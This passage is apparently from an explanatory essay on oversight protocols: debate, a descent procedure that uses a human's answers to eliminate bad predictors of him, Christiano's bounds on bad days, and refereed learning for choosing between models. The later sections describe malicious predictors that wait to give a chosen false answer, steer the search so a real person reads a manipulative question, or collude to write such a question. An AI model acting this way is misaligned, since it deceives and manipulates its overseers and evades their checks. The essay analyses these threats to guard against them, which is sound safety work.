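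#### How the odds change with depth

If Alice's answer at the root is wrong, Bob moves to another wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ in each round. Unless Alice has already lost, he therefore reaches a false claim at the bottom with probability at least ρ^(−d). Li and colleagues repeat the debate about ρ^d log n times, where n is the length of the question, so that a wrong answer is very unlikely to survive.

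If each claim has 99 sub-claims and ρ is 4, the difference from an exhaustive search is large:

| Rounds (d) | ρ^d | Claims at the bottom of the tree (99^d) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 99 |
| 3 | 64 | 970,299 |
| 10 | about 1 million | about 9 × 10¹⁹ |

With three rounds, one debate catches a wrong answer with probability at least 1/64. Running 293 debates raises the chance to 99% and takes at most 293 human answers. However, ρ^d still grows exponentially with depth, and there is no saving when ρ equals q. The two are equal when Alice keeps splitting a claim into two halves that must both be true, as in a search for a single bad clause in a contract.

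The guarantee is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate because it applies to each question separately, and honesty is the best strategy for either side whatever the other does. But an honest Alice still has to be able to answer every sub-claim, while Bob, who attacks the argument, does not.

#### Why nobody can do much better

Li and colleagues also proved a lower bound that closely matches their protocol. It applies when the checker can ask for human judgments but can't inspect how people reach them. Suppose every split in a tree has a ρ of at least 4, the tree has three levels of splits, and the bottom questions are all different. Any method that gives the right root answer 99% of the time must then use at least 63 human judgments, even if an honest Bob helps choose the questions.

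The proof starts from the fact that, however the checker spreads its questions over the tree, there is always some set of answers that would change the root but that the checker is unlikely to ask about. If 99 sub-claims must all be true and the checker asks about ten of them, at least one sub-claim has no more than a 10 in 99 chance of being checked, so a mistake in that sub-claim would usually go unnoticed.

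The bound does not contradict the descent, which needs only one human answer. The bound counts every human judgment that Bob and the judge look up, while a good predictor can predict Hugh's answers without looking them up. The earlier debate protocol, which requires a full transcript, also uses only one human answer, but it takes as much work as going through all 970,299 claims at the bottom of the tree.

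Li and colleagues suggest that a better protocol might use something about how human judgment works, instead of treating it as a source of answers that nobody can examine. They find it implausible that a protocol could do this in the way the strongest existing proof systems require, because that would be like reading the code behind a person's judgment.

### What it is worth to know every sub-answer

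We can use Bob's method in Hugh's tree if one predictor correctly predicts all of Hugh's steps but not all the answers. This adaptation is not in the paper, and it assumes that the answers are yes or no and that Hugh always answers the same question the same way. Suppose A is such a predictor and B is self-consistent but wrong at the root. The procedure starts with B's answer and picks one of Hugh's sub-questions at random, using Bob's weights. It continues down the tree until A and B predict different local steps or it reaches the bottom. Each attempt has a probability of at least ρ^(−d) of finding a step that B gets wrong, where ρ is the highest sensitivity of any split along the way.

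Hugh doesn't have to take part in the unsuccessful attempts, because A can predict his steps. He answers only once, when the predictors disagree about a step. If neither predictor could reliably predict his steps, he would have to judge the result of every attempt himself. In the three-level tree with a ρ of 4, he could have to give 293 answers instead of one.

There is no good way to handle a split that is too sensitive. In a debate, Alice loses for choosing it, but in Hugh's tree neither predictor is to blame, so the procedure would have to make many more attempts or leave the dispute unsettled. In the search for a divisor of 91, ρ is 2 at each of the three splits, so an attempt succeeds one time in eight. For RSA-2048, the same method would need about 10³⁰⁸ attempts.

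A good predictor gets every sub-answer right, so it can identify which of B's sub-answers is wrong at each level. This reduces the number of attempts from about ρ^d to one.

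## Repeated use against many predictors

Anyone who built predictors of Hugh would probably use them on many questions, and might have more than two predictors. Taylor's original proposal had n predictors, one of which was good. Her sketch of the descent follows a single disagreement. It leaves open how the search works when a hundred predictors give several different answers, and how many human answers it needs over years of use.

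### One human answer for each bad predictor

The simplest extension picks any two predictors that differ at the root and runs the descent on them. But if both are bad, they can agree on a false sub-answer and lead the search out of Hugh's real tree. We can avoid this by running the descent on all the remaining predictors together. (This version and its proof are not in Taylor's comment.)

1. Ask every remaining predictor for its root answer. If they all agree, output that answer.
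2. Otherwise, start at the root and compare the local steps that the predictors expect. If these are not all the same, ask Hugh, remove every predictor that was wrong about his step, and return to 1.
3. If the steps are all the same, move to a sub-question on which the predictors do not all agree, and compare their local steps there.
4. If there is no such sub-question, all the predictors expect Hugh to reach the same result from the parts. Remove every predictor whose own answer differs from that result, and return to 1.

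Assume that Hugh's answers are fixed, his tree is finite and one predictor is good. As with two predictors, the procedure never removes the good one, and the search stays inside Hugh's real tree and must end. Hugh answers only when at least two predictors expect different steps. His answer can match only one of those steps, so each answer removes at least one predictor. At most n − 1 predictors can be removed, so the procedure needs at most n − 1 human answers, however large the tree is and however many root questions arrive. Every root answer it outputs is right, because the good predictor is among those that agree on it.

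KWIK learning has the same limit for fixed answers, but it requires the human to answer the disputed question itself, while here he performs only one local step.

One root question can use up several of the n − 1 answers. Suppose that in the prime tree, A is right, B counts 9 as a prime, and C counts 15 as a prime.

| Leading bits | Numbers covered | A's count | B's count | C's count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
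| none (the root) | 0 to 15 | 6 | 7 | 7 | the descent starts |
| 0 | 0 to 7 | 4 | 4 | 4 | no dispute |
| 1 | 8 to 15 | 2 | 3 | 3 | the descent moves here |
| 10 | 8 to 11 | 1 | 2 | 1 | the descent moves here |
| 100 | 8 and 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | the descent moves here |
| 1000 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no dispute |
| 1001 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | the descent moves here and stops |

Hugh says that 9 is not prime, which removes B. A and C still differ at the root, so a second descent leads to 15 and removes C. A majority vote at the root would have chosen 7.

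With 100 predictors, seven human answers would be enough if each answer removed half of the remaining predictors. In the worst case, every bad predictor makes a different mistake and each answer removes only one. For the 100-bit prime tree, removing 99 predictors one at a time would take up to 99 human answers and about 1.5 million predictor calls.

### Christiano's count of bad days

Christiano's Arbital article gives similar limits on the number of bad days in his original problem, where there is no tree and a human answers one question in 100,000.

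If the human answers a random question each day, Christiano's limit is 1,000,000 bad days, or about 2,700 years' worth. This follows from his assumptions. On a bad day, the predictor's expected loss over all 100,000 questions is at least one bit higher than GoodEnough's, so a random question adds at least 1/100,000 of a bit to its excess loss on average. The total excess can't go above 10 bits.

The limit falls to 1,000 if the predictor keeps an explicit list of weighted hypotheses, at least 1/1,000 of which, by weight, do about as well as GoodEnough. The human then answers the most contested question each day. Christiano attributes this result to standard techniques and does not prove it, but the argument is short when human answers are fixed. Suppose the system always outputs the answer with the most weight behind it. If that answer is wrong, the good hypotheses give a different one, so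 at least 1/1,000 of the original weight is on the other side. The most contested question divides the hypotheses at least as much. The human's answer to it, whatever it is, removes at least 1/1,000 of the original weight, none of it from the good hypotheses, so this can happen at most 999 times.

With n equally weighted hypotheses, one of them good, the same argument gives n − 1.

| Method | What it requires | Limit |
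|---|---|---|
| A random question each day | One opaque predictor | 1,000,000 bad days |
| The most contested question each day | A weighted list, at least 1/1,000 of it good | 1,000 bad days |
| The descent | A list of n predictors, one of them good | n − 1 human answers |

Christiano didn't think any strategy could guarantee fewer than about 1,000 bad days. In his worst case, many equally likely models each make one idiosyncratic prediction, so a human answer exposes only one of them. He wrote that he would be very happy with any limit that did not depend on the number of questions. The n − 1 limit doesn't depend on the number of questions or the number of nodes in the tree.

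However, the limit of n − 1 human answers would be useless if the list contained every 100-bit program, because n would then be about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

The descent can also need far more human answers than the rule of asking the most contested question. Suppose there are a million equally weighted hypotheses and 1,000 of them are good. Without a tree, the human's answer on a bad day removes at least 1,000 hypotheses. In a tree, Hugh can't answer the root question directly, and 1,000 hypotheses that are wrong about it may each be wrong at a different node. If so, a descent ends at one of those nodes and removes only one hypothesis, so the worst case is 999,000 human answers.

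### Why one opaque system offers no list

A neural network outputs one prediction, and nobody can read off a set of rival hypotheses with their weights. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues retell a story in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* in which the US army trained a network to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. In the training pictures, all the Soviet tanks stood in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so the network learned to recognise brightness. A system with two explicit hypotheses, one about tanks and one about brightness, would find that they disagree about an American tank in sunshine, and could ask a person to label that picture. The network can't find this disagreement because it has only the brightness rule.

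Christiano considered having the predictor generate questions that it would answer badly. If it answers one badly, the human's reply improves it directly. If it answers well but would have failed on another question, it has wrongly forecast its own failures, and training can correct that forecast. He was even willing to assume that GoodEnough could forecast which questions the predictor would get wrong. But he could not tell from outside whether a bad score was the predictor's fault or the result of an unpredictable human.

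Developers could make a list by training several networks. The n − 1 limit would then apply only if one of them were good, and models tend to share mistakes. Taylor and colleagues cite a version of KWIK learning that works even if no hypothesis on the list is correct, but the number of human labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of variables, even for simple linear rules. They also suggest replacing the list with a probability distribution over the answers to all possible questions. This might work if the distribution is a mixture with one good component, but computing with it exactly would be intractable.

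### Predictors that wait

The n − 1 limit restricts how many disputes can occur, but they can occur at any time. A bad predictor triggers no check while it agrees with the others at the root, so it can agree for ten years and then give its one false answer on a question it chooses. A long period without disputes is therefore little evidence that the remaining predictors are good.

When one predictor is good, the procedure still won't output a false answer, because it outputs nothing until the dispute is over, but the delay can do harm. Taylor pointed out that the predictors might disagree at a moment when the system should not have to stop and ask a human. Several bad predictors could also answer correctly until a particular question and then all get it wrong. If 99 of them were each wrong about a different step, and each human answer took ten minutes, settling one root question could take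 16.5 hours. An operator who couldn't wait that long would have to act on an unchecked answer.

As a partial remedy, Taylor proposed forecasting the questions that are likely to come up and looking for one on which the predictors disagree, so that Hugh can settle the dispute while there is still time. She wanted this search to be weak, meaning that it should not look inside the predictors or go through a huge number of possible questions. A powerful search would let a malicious predictor choose what Hugh reads, because the predictor could disagree about one carefully written text and the search would find it. A weak search finds a question that has low mutual information with the predictors' internals, which means the internals had little influence on the choice.

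A rough calculation, which is not Taylor's, shows how much protection this gives. Suppose a process that the predictors can't influence supplies 1,000 likely questions, and the search picks one on which they disagree. That choice conveys at most about 10 bits of information about the predictors. If one in a billion ordinary questions is harmful, the chance that any of the 1,000 is harmful is at most one in a million, whatever the predictors do.

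The same calculation shows the remedy's main weakness. If the question that triggers a predictor makes up one in a million of those that arise, a sample of 1,000 will include it only about 0.1% of the time. A sample of a million would include it 63% of the time, but the chance of including a harmful question could also rise a thousandfold.

The forecast questions, like the planted questions that expose a bluff, must look real. Otherwise, a predictor can agree with the others during the rehearsal and disagree later.

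### Questions that harm the person who reads them

A question can do harm simply because someone reads it. For example, it might contain an argument designed to persuade Hugh of something false or dangerous. In Taylor's original system, a malicious predictor can only wait for such a question to come up naturally, and these questions should be rare if the rest of the system works properly.

The descent gives a malicious predictor more influence, because the predictor can choose where to answer wrongly and so lead the search to almost any node that could affect the root. If one of the tree's 10³⁰ questions is harmful, the predictor might be able to cause the real Hugh to be asked that question.

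#### Whether a sound tree can contain them

As Taylor told Christiano, a question that is unsafe for a real person is usually also unsafe inside the tree. The copy of Hugh who receives it is just as easy to persuade as the real one. He writes his answer under its influence, the copy above him reads that answer, and the damage can spread to the root. Nobody should want the output of such a tree, even from a perfect predictor.

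Taylor allowed one exception, when a computer program processes the answer and no human reads it. Suppose a copy of Hugh reads a manipulative text, but a program accepts only a number from 0 to 16 from him and adds it to a total. The manipulation can make the number wrong, but no persuasive text can be passed up the tree. A developer might accept that risk in the tree, where the affected copy is imaginary. But the descent could still end at that node, and a real person would then have to read the text.

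The exception matters because restricting Hugh to numbers, choices and templates makes answers easier to compare and also keeps harmful text from spreading. The better the tree limits the damage, the less we can learn from its root answer about whether its questions are safe to read. Majority votes among many copies have a similar effect, since the other copies would outvote a few manipulated ones.

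Taylor's argument is strongest for trees in which people read one another's answers freely. Even then, it supports only a general expectation, because she claimed that most, not all, ways of asking an unsafe question would be unsafe. Her algorithm assumes that no question in "(a sample of) the tree" is unsafe. A sample is weak protection against an opponent that chooses the node, because the opponent needs only one harmful question and a sample of a large tree could miss them all.

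Manipulating the real Hugh also does more damage than manipulating a copy, because a manipulated copy spoils only one answer in one tree, while the real Hugh, once manipulated, may go on to judge every later dispute.

#### Two bad predictors can write the question

When the descent compares only two predictors and both are bad, they don't even need to find a harmful question in the tree. In Taylor's form, Hugh's second question consists of Z followed by the agreed answer to Y. Two malicious predictors can both claim that a copy of Hugh would answer Y with a page of manipulative text. They then predict different steps for the question that contains this text, and the procedure shows it to Hugh. (This attack is not in Taylor's comment.)

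Comparing all the predictors at once prevents the attack if one of them is good. The good predictor gives a different answer to Y, so the search moves to Y, a question from Hugh's real tree. But if no predictor is good, the predictors can still write the question.

### Choosing a model before a dispute arises

The descent deals with a disagreement only when a root question exposes it. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) describes a newer method that compares two models over every question that might arise, however rare. A learner with few resources has access to two powerful provers, one of which is honest. The models are black boxes, unlike the programs in refereed delegation.

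In one example, a researcher must choose between two AI models that predict how proteins interact. The researcher wants to check as few cases as possible, because each check requires making and purifying the proteins and imaging them with a specialised electron microscope.

In the simplest version, each prediction is either right or wrong. This is called zero-one loss. Cases on which the models agree don't help the learner choose, so the learner needs a random sample of the cases on which they differ. These may be too rare to find by chance. If two models differ on 1,000 of about a billion possible inputs, a random draw will find one of these about once in a million attempts. The provers help the learner find them:

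1. One prover states the total probability of the inputs on which the models differ, and the totals for the two halves of the input range.
2. The other prover names a half whose total is false. They split that half and continue until one input remains, which the learner can check.
3. After exchanging roles, they have a certified total. The learner picks a random number between zero and that total, and asks which disputed input the running total reaches at that point. The learner checks the reply by certifying more totals, and repeats this to collect a sample.
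4. The learner asks both provers for the truth about each sampled input. The first time they differ, the learner looks up the truth and afterwards relies only on the prover that was right.
5. The learner chooses the model that made fewer mistakes on the sample.

The first two steps closely resemble descending the prime tree. If a total is false and the two halves add up to it, at least one half must be false too. Step 4 extends the saving to the whole sample, because a single check against the truth is enough to identify the dishonest prover.

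#### What the learner gets

For any ε above zero, the chosen model's loss is at most (1 + ε) times the better model's loss, except with a small probability that the learner sets in advance. If ε is 0.1 and the better model is wrong 1% of the time, the chosen one is wrong at most 1.1% of the time. The guarantee also holds when mistakes are extremely rare. With a single prover, the learner would have to look up the truth for almost every possible input to get the same guarantee.

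The sample can still be large. On yes-or-no questions, a model that makes at least 10% more mistakes than its rival is wrong on at least 52.4% of the cases where they differ. To detect such a small difference with 95% confidence, the paper's formula requires about 21,000 cases. The learner looks up the answer to only one, but the provers have to know the answers to the rest, which could take thousands of experiments in the protein example.

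When some mistakes are worse than others, the guarantee weakens to a factor of 3 + ε. If the better model's estimates are wrong by £10 on average, the chosen model's could be wrong by slightly more than £30. A model might be slightly better on nearly every input but disastrously wrong on one, so the learner samples inputs in proportion to both their probability and the distance between the models' predictions. If two predictions are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth, but the distance doesn't show which one, and this reduces accuracy somewhat.

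#### What it costs the provers

The provers may need time that grows exponentially with the length of the input, because they have to sum over all possible inputs. Canetti and colleagues proved that no general protocol with a purely multiplicative guarantee can avoid this if the models are black boxes. Two models might each give an unusual answer on a single hidden input, and a prover would have to search nearly all possible inputs to find either one. Access to the models' code doesn't solve the problem, since a fast protocol could then solve logic puzzles that computer scientists believe take exponential time.

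The work is manageable for some simple models. If each model depends on only ten known bits of the input, the provers have to consider at most 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations, even when the full input has 1,000 bits.

#### A good model and a right answer

Applying the method to Hugh requires a truth that the learner can look up. Nobody can look up the tree's answer to a root question, but Hugh can supply the truth about a local step, provided that he always answers the same question in the same way. Refereed learning could therefore choose the predictor that makes fewer mistakes about his steps. (This application is not in the paper.)

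The chosen predictor could still be wrong about the question at hand. A predictor that was wrong about one local step in a billion would be better than a rival that was wrong about two, but it would still be far from a good predictor of the 100-bit tree. The descent has the opposite weakness. In the wedding example, it removed a predictor for being 10p out on the price of fuel, although the winner was wrong about the train fare. Refereed learning would weigh all of each predictor's mistakes and wouldn't need either predictor to be good.

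Refereed learning could also expose a predictor that gives wrong answers only on rare questions, without waiting for those questions to come up, if the learner can choose which inputs to look up. Canetti and colleagues proved that a learner who sees the truth only for randomly drawn inputs needs on the order of 1/η of them to keep the extra error below η, even with two provers. The same limit applies to someone who only watches ordinary questions arrive.

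That ability brings back the danger of harmful questions. Suppose a malicious predictor differs from a good one on a single harmful question, which has a one in a billion chance of coming up. Every case in the learner's sample will then be that question, and Hugh will be asked it if a dishonest prover disputes the truth about it.
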